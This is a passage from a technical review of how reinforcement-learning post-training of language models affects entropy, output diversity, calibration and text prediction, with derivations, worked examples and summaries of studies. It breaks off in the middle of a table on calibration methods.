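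where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $q(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When one puts this into $J$, the reference terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity, which also shows that any other policy's objective value is below the maximum by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

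Suppose the reference model answers in proportion to its beliefs and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal odds of A against B are $\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} = 1.5 \times 7.39 = 11.1$, so the model answers A about 92% of the time. Other beliefs and anchor strengths give the following probabilities of answering A:

| Belief that A is right | Strong anchor (β = 1) | Weaker anchor (β = 0.1) | No anchor |
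|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 76.9% | 100% |
| 60% | 64.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| 70% | 77.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 90% | 95.2% | 99.996% | 100% |

In both anchored columns the output still rises with the belief. If $p$ is the belief that A is right, the log-odds of the output are $\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$, which increases with $p$. Someone who knows $\beta$ can therefore work backwards from an output of 91.7% to a belief of 60%. This requires a calibrated reference, a training run that reached its optimum and exact access to the model's probabilities. Estimating those probabilities by sampling answers would work poorly, since it takes hundreds of samples to tell 99.2% from 99.996%.

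Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy that maximizes expected reward always outputs the answer most likely to be correct, whether the model gives that answer a 51% or a 99% chance. The outputs then show which answer the model prefers, but no longer how confident it is.

### Equally rewarded answers keep their odds

Dividing the formula for $\pi^*$ at one answer by the formula at another removes $Z$:

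$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(q(y_1)-q(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If two answers have the same expected reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference model, for every positive $\beta$. When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, a smaller $\beta$ makes wrong answers rarer but does not change the proportions among correct ones. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

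Li, Zheng and colleagues checked this in small transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several tokens earn the same reward. They compared the trained policy's log-odds among those tokens with the reference model's, where a slope of 1 means that training preserved the log-odds exactly. For $\beta$ of 0.04 or more, the slopes were between 0.93 and 1.02. Without an anchor, policy-gradient training concentrated each group of equally rewarded tokens on a single token, whatever text came before. With GRPO, the shift from concentrating on one token to preserving the log-odds happened somewhere between $\beta = 0.003$ and $0.02$.

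### How variety collapses even with an anchor

An anchor may not protect variety, even though it preserves odds. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual settings make the optimum itself narrow, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce repetitive outputs. They find that with a weak anchor, the optimum is concentrated on one high-reward region whichever direction of the KL divergence is used. Many researchers had blamed the direction, because minimising the divergence in one direction tends to pick out a single peak of a distribution, while minimising it in the other tends to cover all the peaks.

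Part of the reason is the exponential in the odds formula. If two good answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the optimal policy is 2.7 times as likely to produce the better one at $\beta = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.01$. On their paper's project page, GX-Chen and colleagues give $\beta = 0.001$ as an example of a weak anchor, and at that value the ratio is about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$.

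Correctness checks mostly give correct answers equal scores, but reward models trained on human preferences give graded scores, and differences in score need not reflect quality. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, people who compare answers systematically favour familiar-sounding text. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha$ times the log-probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The optimal policy then raises the reference model's probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, odds of three to one between two answers with otherwise equal rewards become nine to one.

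When rewards are equal, the optimum also keeps the reference model's biases. If the reference prefers one correct method to another by 100 to 1, so does the optimum, and lowering $\beta$ does not change that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues call this collapse, but "inheritance" seems a better word, since the correct answers are as varied as before. Making the two methods equally likely at $\beta=0.1$ would require adding $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$ to the rarer one's reward. GX-Chen and colleagues base their training method on this calculation, and they report that it makes outputs more varied with no loss of quality.

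A real network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in that case, training with a weak anchor drifts towards policies that give almost the same output every time. Suppose, for example, that the reference model spreads half its probability evenly over 100 correct answers and the other half over wrong ones, and that the network can learn only two policies. The varied policy uses all 100 correct answers equally but gives a wrong one 2% of the time, while the repetitive policy always gives the same correct answer. The varied policy has an average reward of 0.98 and a divergence of 0.60 from the reference, compared with 1 and 5.30 for the repetitive one. Training favours the varied policy when $\beta$ is above roughly 0.004. Below that, it favours the repetitive one, because the anchor is too weak to outweigh the 0.02 difference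 in reward. The prediction is qualitative, so how often this happens in large models is an open question.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that if the reference gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimum. But that probability can be so small that no user would ever see the answer. In the A-or-B example with $\beta=0.001$, the optimum gives B a probability of about $10^{-87}$.

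### How entropy falls during training

These results describe where training would end, and most current recipes have no anchor, so how each update changes the entropy also matters. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The advantage $A(a)$ of an action is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Policy-gradient training raises the logits of actions with positive advantage and lowers the others.

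Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the effect on entropy. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\bigr).$$

In a variant called natural policy gradient, the factor $\pi(a)$ disappears and the change in entropy is $-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi(a), A(a))$. In both formulas, entropy falls when the likelier actions are also the better ones, and rises when reward favours unlikely actions.

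In the running example the average reward is 0.52, so A has an advantage of +0.08 and B of −0.12. A is also the more likely answer, so the covariance is positive (about 0.019 in the natural-gradient version) and entropy falls. If A still started out more likely but B were right 60% of the time, entropy would rise until the two answers were equally likely and then fall.

Entropy therefore falls from the first update when the model already tends to give higher probabilities to outputs that earn more reward. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) also conclude that entropy will decrease if the starting model is already well calibrated to the reward. The good calibration of base models is thus one reason reward training makes them overconfident.

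Cui and colleagues derived the formula for an idealised policy with a separate logit for every action in every context, whereas a real network shares its weights across contexts. They tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The measured covariance and the loss of entropy followed very similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's likely answers are more often right.

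A few tokens account for most of the increase in certainty. At the first training step, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.654 among the top 0.02%, nearly 2,000 times as high. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a 1.5B reasoning model over its first 50 training steps.

The update rule also helps explain why unanchored training can settle on one of several equally good answers. In ordinary policy gradient, the logit of an action changes by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, so when two answers have the same positive advantage, the likelier one gains more. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 and a wrong one 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4, but their logits rise by $0.20\eta$ and $0.04\eta$. The gap between their logits widens with every step.

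Natural policy gradient doesn't have this bias. It raises both logits by the same amount, and in the A-or-B example $T$ steps widen the gap between the logits by $\eta T(q(A)-q(B))$. An anchor with $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$ would widen the gap by exactly the same amount at its optimum. An unanchored run that stops early can therefore leave traces of the old belief in the output, which fade as training continues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL term can only oppose.

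### Is accuracy bought with entropy?

Cui and colleagues also measured how entropy and accuracy move together. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an anchor. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The relationship fitted a simple curve,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on test problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy the curve gives a maximum accuracy of $b-a$. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

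This forecast, though impressive, doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Both change quickly at first and then level off, as they would if they shared a common cause. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, since other groups saw different patterns with different starting models or data. ProRL, a model trained with an unusually long RLVR run, even gained accuracy while its token entropy rose.

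The ceiling in the fitted curve depends on the training recipe as well as the model. When the researchers restricted updates on the tiny fraction of tokens with the highest covariance, one version of the method kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did and raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2%. An ordinary KL penalty also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy, which helps explain why so many developers leave it out.

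More entropy isn't always better. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, describes one run whose entropy stayed high while its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. Petrenko and colleagues found that a model's entropy throughout training predicted its test accuracy better than its entropy at the end did. This fits the idea that variety helps a model find good solutions and matters less once it has found them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats it as an open question whether entropy affects performance directly.

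### Clipping and rounding errors

Some of the lost entropy comes from engineering choices. GRPO often makes several updates with one batch of sampled answers. To keep the model from changing too much, a rule called clipping ignores further changes to a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, because a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before its updates stop, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%.

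Xu and colleagues confirmed this token by token. Clipping at the upper limit mostly blocked updates that would have raised entropy, while clipping at the lower limit mostly blocked updates that would have reduced it. Clip-higher, a popular modification used in DAPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, which allows more of the updates that raise entropy. Petrenko and colleagues prove that when the ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, entropy can fall by at most 20% per batch. This guarantee is weak, because ten such falls in a row would leave only 11% of the original entropy.

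They also traced part of the problem to rounding. Many training programs round the log-probabilities to bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, before computing the ratio. The ratio is the exponential of the difference between two log-probabilities, and exponentiation magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 become factors of 1.105 and 0.905, which average slightly more than 1. The computed ratio is therefore too high on average, so good actions reach the upper limit too early and bad actions reach the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of what clip-higher is meant to achieve.

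Numerical errors can have a large effect on entropy. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by operating apps. Entropy collapsed under the usual settings but rose rapidly after they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format. They suggest that some earlier reports of entropy collapse were numerical artefacts.

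Rounding in the ratio can't be the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight updates per batch and with only one. A single update needs no ratio to an older policy, so there is no clipping that rounding could distort. Entropy still fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero in both runs, mostly in the first 50 steps. In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, however, a method with one update per batch kept considerably more entropy than GRPO, which lost almost 90%. The starting models may explain the difference. A model specialised in mathematics already puts high probability on good solutions, and the covariance formula predicts that entropy collapses quickly in such models.

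### Certainty inherited from written reasoning

Reasoning before answering can also make a model look certain. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested three Qwen3 models on commonsense questions and on judging whether prompts were safe. They sampled 64 responses to each question and recorded the probability of the final answer token, such as the letter "B". Depending on the model and the task, this probability was above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, whether the answer was right or wrong.

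The researchers suspected that the answer token simply repeats a conclusion the model has already written. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases and was again almost certain of it. The probability of the answer token therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is right.

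The uncertainty can still exist one step earlier, in the choice of what reasoning to write. For an answer $y$ and possible reasoning texts $r$,

$$P(y \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{question})\, P(y \mid r, \text{question}).$$

If 60% of a model's reasoning texts lead to answer A and 40% to B, repeated sampling gives a 60/40 split, even though the final token in each sample can have a probability close to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues used repeated sampling when they found that base models that reasoned first were underconfident. The final token's probability alone could have made those models look overconfident.

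Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot fix the overconfidence because the model produces almost no moderately confident responses for training to reinforce. A simpler obstacle is that the reward gives no credit for calibration even if such responses exist, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether its token had a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

Their results do not show that reinforcement learning created this certainty. The starting Qwen3 models, which they call "base", already reasoned before answering and had probably been through post-training. On CommonsenseQA, GRPO lowered the smallest model's ECE from 0.299 to 0.244, but its error rate fell by about the same amount, from 32.5% to 26.3%, so its confidence hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ECE to 0.074, but it also taught the model to answer without writing any reasoning, so the improvement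 may come from the different loss, the missing reasoning, or both.

In the 60/40 case, reward training also changes which reasoning the model produces. Reasoning that leads to A gets more reward on average, so it becomes more common, and the split between sampled answers moves towards 100/0, as it did for direct answers. Sampling many answers then no longer reveals the uncertainty either.

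## Do reinforcement-trained models become worse at predicting text?

The claim that reinforcement-trained models become worse at predicting text comes from *Predicting vs. Acting*, which Li, Shi and colleagues published in July 2024. The paper compares two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with chat assistants built on them. The assistants are Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, both built on Llama 2, and a tuned version of OLMo. The paper calls all of these assistants RLHF models. They are older than the reasoning models now trained with RLVR, so the results are not direct evidence about RLVR.

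The main test was perplexity on nine collections of text. Three held typical pretraining material (Wikipedia, web pages and research papers), and two held research papers and BBC news stories written after the models were developed. The other four held instructions and conversations with assistants. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine. This is expected for Wikipedia, since the base models were trained to continue web pages and the assistants were then trained for something else. The higher perplexity on conversations is more informative, because such text closely resembles what assistants learn from.

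### Ranking tokens and retraining

An RLHF model might give the possible next tokens distorted probabilities but still rank them correctly. To check this, Li, Shi and colleagues used the Shannon game, which counts how many wrong tokens a model ranks above the right one. They ran it on LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which the model predicts the last word.

| Model | Exact matches, base → RLHF | Average wrong guesses, base → RLHF |
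|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.4% → 56.7% | 7.62 → 9.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.6% → 66.5% | 6.18 → 8.64 |

Sharpening or flattening a distribution doesn't change the order of the tokens, so it cannot explain these losses. The 70B model still predicted the exact word almost as often as before, so most of its loss came from passages where it ranked the right word further down.

Li, Shi and colleagues also trained both the base and the RLHF models further on text from the nine collections. The RLHF models remained worse at predicting text, even on instructions and conversations. This shows that the lost ability is hard to recover, but not that it is gone. The base models also improved during this training, so the RLHF models had to improve faster to catch up, and a longer run might have closed the gap. The researchers claim only that recovery is not trivial. More controlled experiments are needed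 to determine whether RLHF erased the knowledge or left it unused.

The comparison also can't show which stage of training made the assistants worse at predicting text. They had learned from example answers (SFT) before their preference training, for which the developers of Tulu 2 and OLMo used DPO. SFT caused most of the loss of diversity in the later Olmo 3 models, and it could also have caused much of the loss in text prediction here.

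### Confident about its own text

When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. Li, Shi and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that the two kinds of model produced about equally varied wording, but the RLHF model was still more confident.

The answers also shared long passages. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about the length of a sentence. The researchers aligned the answers with software that biologists use for DNA sequences and found that the shared passages came in the same order from one answer to the next, with the most overlap near the beginning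 and the end. They call these passages anchor spans and interpret them as an implicit outline, which lets the model vary the wording in between and still produce a coherent answer.

There is some evidence of this planning inside the network. A linear classifier given the activity in a late layer predicted the next few tokens more accurately for an RLHF model's own text than for a base model's. However, the RLHF model's text also repeats itself more from sample to sample, which could explain the result without any planning.

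### Must an agent be a worse predictor?

Li, Shi and colleagues argue that the trade-off would remain even with better training methods. A model writes a long answer one token at a time, and each token limits what can follow. If every token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, 39% of 500-token answers will be ruined. A base model can't avoid such risks, because it is trained to reproduce the variety of human text, including unusual continuations.

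An agent, by contrast, benefits from control over what happens next. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action depends on the states it leads to, so planning would be pointless if every action led to the same mixture of states. An agent that could choose its next state freely would do at least as well as one whose next state depended partly on chance. For a language model, much of the uncertainty about the rest of an answer comes from its own later choices, so it can plan better by making those choices predictable. But to predict text well, it has to preserve the text's true uncertainty. The paper concludes that a network of fixed capacity must give up some ability at either prediction or planning to improve at the other.

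Acting as an agent and predicting text mostly place demands on different text, which weakens the case that they conflict. An agent needs to predict its own future words, whereas a text predictor is tested on words written by others. The demands conflict only where the model cannot tell which task it has. If people give answer A 60% of the time and A earns the most reward, a predictor and an agent need different probabilities for A. But if the context shows whether a person or the assistant is about to speak, as chat templates do, one network can give A 60% for the person and 99% for the assistant.

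The measurements on human text also fit the argument badly. The RLHF models' distributions on this text were slightly wider than the base models', with more tokens above a probability of one in 100 million. They should have been narrower if overconfidence were the reason RLHF models predicted people poorly. This threshold mostly measures the tail of the distribution, but the result suggests that overconfidence on the model's own text and poor prediction of other text are separate effects. The second looks more like ordinary forgetting. Rewarding good answers does not train the network to keep predicting Wikipedia well, so that ability can decay even if the network has the capacity to retain it.

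If limited capacity caused the loss, larger models should lose less. The Shannon game results are mixed. The drop in exact matches shrank from 11.7 points in the 7B model to 1.1 points in the 70B model, but the increase in wrong guesses was about the same, at 2.4 and 2.5. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, found that post-trained models were worse at a range of tasks that require unpredictability. It leaves open whether the trade-off is inherent.

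### Why reinforcement learning can forget less than imitation

If the problem is forgetting, the training method should matter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL anchor. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT runs imitated correct solutions by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including the MMLU exam and a programming test. As the reinforcement-trained models improved at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models lost some of their old abilities as they improved, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

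To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and, when shown a handwritten digit, to name any digit of the same parity. They then trained it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the network's outputs on the digit task before and after this second round of training. It explained 96% of the variation, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

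The training method mattered only because it affected this divergence. SFT on the correct digit labels closest to the original network's own answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, a method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took all its examples from other models, did about as badly as SFT. Learning from the model's own outputs (on-policy data) therefore protects old abilities.

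Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 30%, another 10%, and wrong answers 60%. Training could remove the wrong answers and keep the 3:1 ratio between the correct ones, a divergence of 1.32 bits from the starting model. It could also make the model always give the likelier correct answer, at 1.74 bits, or imitate a teacher who always gives the rarer one, at 3.32 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training ends at the first solution, which is closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that each update fits the model almost perfectly to its own rewarded samples. In practice, policy gradient without an anchor to the starting model tends towards the second solution. That is still much closer to the starting model than the third, so reinforcement learning can remove a lot of variety but cause little forgetting.

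Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, even when it used correct answers from the starting model. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new answers for each pass through the data. Removing the KL anchor from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) also suggests that forgetting depends on the training data. In models that handle images and text, SFT on solutions from a reinforcement-trained model disturbed an earlier skill less than SFT on solutions from GPT-4o.

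However, reinforcement learning does not always cause less forgetting than SFT. Chen and colleagues also simulated the two methods with bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move from an old task to a new one, it lost 70% of its overlap with the old task under the equivalent of reinforcement learning and 64% under the equivalent of SFT. When the model had two curves, reinforcement learning could move one and leave the other nearly untouched, while SFT lost 12% of the overlap. Real language models are probably more like the second case, since they already behave differently in different contexts.

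These findings don't refute *Predicting vs. Acting*, because both studies started from instruct models, which had already been through the training that Li, Shi and colleagues blame, and both measured benchmark scores, not perplexity. The closest either study came to a test on ordinary text was Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of the networks' internal activity on random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means two networks treat the same paragraphs as similar, the reinforcement-trained model scored 0.94 against its starting model, and the SFT model scored 0.56.

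### Predicting what people do

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability that Qwen, Llama and Olmo models gave to each person's actual responses. Post-trained models predicted these responses less well than their base models in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruct models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the gap for instruct models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better at the task.

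Overconfidence alone cannot explain the gap, because the post-trained models also guessed people's choices correctly less often. Sharpening a model's probabilities would not change its most likely response, so it would guess correctly as often as before. A different kind of post-training can also improve prediction. A model trained to predict choices in some of these experiments improved by 0.28 standard deviations on new experiments.

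Post-trained models are worse than their base models at predicting some human decisions but better at predicting others. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other multi-round games. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Base models also won about five times as many comparisons when both models received identical prompts, so prompt format did not cause the difference. But post-trained models won about four times as many comparisons on single-round games and about twice as many on choices between lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of the multi-round games.

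Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training shifts predictions towards what people ought to do. This shift improves predictions where people behave roughly in line with normative theory and worsens them once people start to retaliate or return favours. Forgetting alone would not improve some predictions, so post-training seems to change how the model predicts behaviour as well as how much knowledge it retains. Neither study separates reinforcement learning from the other stages of post-training.

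### Text prediction after RLVR

No published study appears to compare a base model's perplexity on ordinary human text before and after RLVR alone. The closest measurement is in *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026), which compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with those of two versions trained directly from it by RLVR. On solutions to competition problems, the distributions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for the other, which had no KL anchor. SFT changed far more positions.

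Such sparse changes suggest that RLVR leaves most of the base model's predictions unchanged. However, the reinforcement-trained models generated the solutions, and the base model was already nearly certain at many of the unchanged positions, such as in the middle of an equation. Human text has more positions where several words could follow, so the figures may not apply to it.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that during RLVR, a model's perplexity rises on solutions that the base model wrote before training, whether they are right or wrong. The base model is necessarily the best predictor of its own samples, so any change to its distribution raises the average loss on them, even if the model has lost no knowledge. The result therefore confirms that the distribution changed, but does not show whether the model became worse at predicting text written by people.

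A more informative test uses reference answers, which do not come from the model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained directly for success had very poor perplexity on such answers, while models rewarded for the log-probability of the reference answer had good success rates and good perplexity. The rewards explain this difference. If a model's probability of the reference answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, its chance of success drops by less than one percentage point, but its loss on that answer doubles from 6.6 to 13.3 bits. A log-probability reward therefore penalizes this fall far more than a success reward does.

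The damage therefore depends on what the reward measures. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses next-token prediction as the reinforcement-learning task. The model reasons before predicting each token and is rewarded when the prediction is correct, and its next-token accuracy improves. But accuracy counts only the top guess, so it can improve while the model's probabilities get worse.

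## Is the missing uncertainty still inside the model?

If a post-trained model still contains uncertainty that its outputs no longer show, a small repair should recover it. Researchers have tried rescaling the outputs, reading the network's internal activity, changing the prompt and adding a little training. A successful repair is evidence that the model kept the information only if the repair did not supply it. Adjusting a single number cannot add information about which questions are difficult, but using a second model can, and fitting millions of parameters to a second model's activity might.

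### What one temperature can repair

Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_i$ by the same number $T$ before the model converts its logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The most likely token stays the same, so the model's top answers and their accuracy do not change.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested temperature adjustment on an RLHF assistant at Anthropic. The assistant's probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. Because the same temperature was applied to every question, it could not add information about individual questions, so the model's outputs must already have separated the easier questions from the harder ones. Post-training had mostly rescaled this model's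 uncertainty. The researchers described the test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

The earlier A-or-B example with a KL anchor suggests why a single temperature can work. In that example, training to the optimum adds $\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$ to the log-odds of a belief $p$. For beliefs near 50%, this multiplies the log-odds by about $1+\frac{1}{2\beta}$, so a temperature equal to that factor nearly restores the original values. With $\beta = 1/3$, the factor is 2.5. Beliefs of 60%, 70% and 90% become outputs of 73%, 89% and 99%, and a temperature of 2.5 turns these back into 60%, 69% and 86%. Anthropic's assistant learned from human preferences, not a correctness check, so the example illustrates the effect but doesn't fully explain that result.

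A single temperature cannot restore lost discrimination. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of two-option question, is right 60% of the time on one and 90% on the other, and training has pushed its confidence to 98% on both. A temperature of 3.54 lowers every 98% to 75%, which is the average accuracy. ECE falls from 0.23 to 0, but both kinds of question still get the same confidence, so it can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be right. With two options, a temperature never changes the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, the order can change slightly, because the result also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability.

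Some current models may state confidence that does not track their accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a 2026 case study, asked six frontier models to identify a young author's answer. For five of them, stated confidence either did not help predict whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. The study used one unusual task and did not test base models, so it does not show that post-training made stated confidence less informative.

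Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, give two reasons why one temperature is too blunt for running text. Only a few tokens in an answer carry its facts, so a temperature fitted to whole answers mostly reflects the other tokens. Overconfidence after RLHF also varies with the type of token. Their method reads the hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes for a token, and predicts a separate temperature for each position. These are the expected calibration errors for Llama 2 7B Chat:

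| Test | No correction | One temperature | One temperature per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

Some of this improvement could come from lowering confidence on every question, which the Brier score helps to check. The model got 47.4% of the MMLU questions right, so reporting 47.4% confidence every time would give a Brier score of 0.249. Using a single temperature gave 0.295, worse than this constant forecast, while using a separate temperature for each token gave 0.227, slightly better. The corrected confidences therefore separate right answers from wrong ones on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, the corrected score was 0.264, worse than the constant forecast's 0.218.

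The extra information probably came from both the model and the repair. The temperature predictor is a full transformer layer trained on answers written by GPT-4, and it could have learned general rules, such as that names and dates are riskier than connecting words. However, a linear predictor achieved an ECE of 0.140 on MMLU, nearly as good as the full layer's 0.125. Much of the useful signal was therefore easy to read from Llama's hidden states. The training loss also mattered, since two other losses gave ECEs of 0.149 and 0.226.

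### Reading the hidden states

A base model can provide a temperature without labelled answers. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) first found where in the network a post-trained model departs from its base model. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's hidden state to get the answer probabilities at that depth.

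On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version had nearly identical probabilities in the early layers. When their final answers matched, the probabilities stayed close at intermediate depths, and the instruct model finished with higher confidence. When their final answers differed, the probabilities split sharply at an intermediate layer. Some split is unavoidable in that group, because it includes only questions with different final answers. The small change on questions where the answers matched is more informative, since it suggests that post-training left the process largely intact and scaled up the confidence at the end.

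Their method, Dual-Align, fits one temperature to both the questions where the models agree and those where they disagree. Where they agree, it matches the instruct model's probabilities to the base model's. Where they disagree, it compares how support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the models diverge, and seeks a temperature that makes the two patterns similar. Matching probabilities on these questions would penalise the instruct model for improving on the base model's answer. The more sharply the models diverge on a question, the more it counts towards matching the layer patterns.

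Using the base model to choose the instruct model's temperature reduced ECE from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma 3 27B. A temperature fitted to labels reached 1.5% for Llama and 2.3% for Qwen, so the base model worked almost as well as the labels. But the base model was used only to choose one number, which could not help the instruct model identify difficult questions. For the same reason, Dual-Align cannot repair lost discrimination.

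*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on the base model. In the simpler of its two methods, the post-trained model answers a question and the base model then processes the same text. The confidence score is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the post-trained model kept any information about its uncertainty, because the score comes from a different model. If the post-trained model answers B and the base model favors C, the base model will give B a low probability, and such disagreements are a natural warning of error.

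Their other method needs the base model only during preparation. Both models process the same questions and answers, and a linear map $\phi(h) = Wh + b$ learns to convert the post-trained model's final hidden states into the base model's. For a new question, the post-trained model's hidden states go through this map and then through the base model's output layer. The rest of the base model does not run. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration errors were:

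| Model | Own probabilities | Base model scores the answer | Mapped hidden states |
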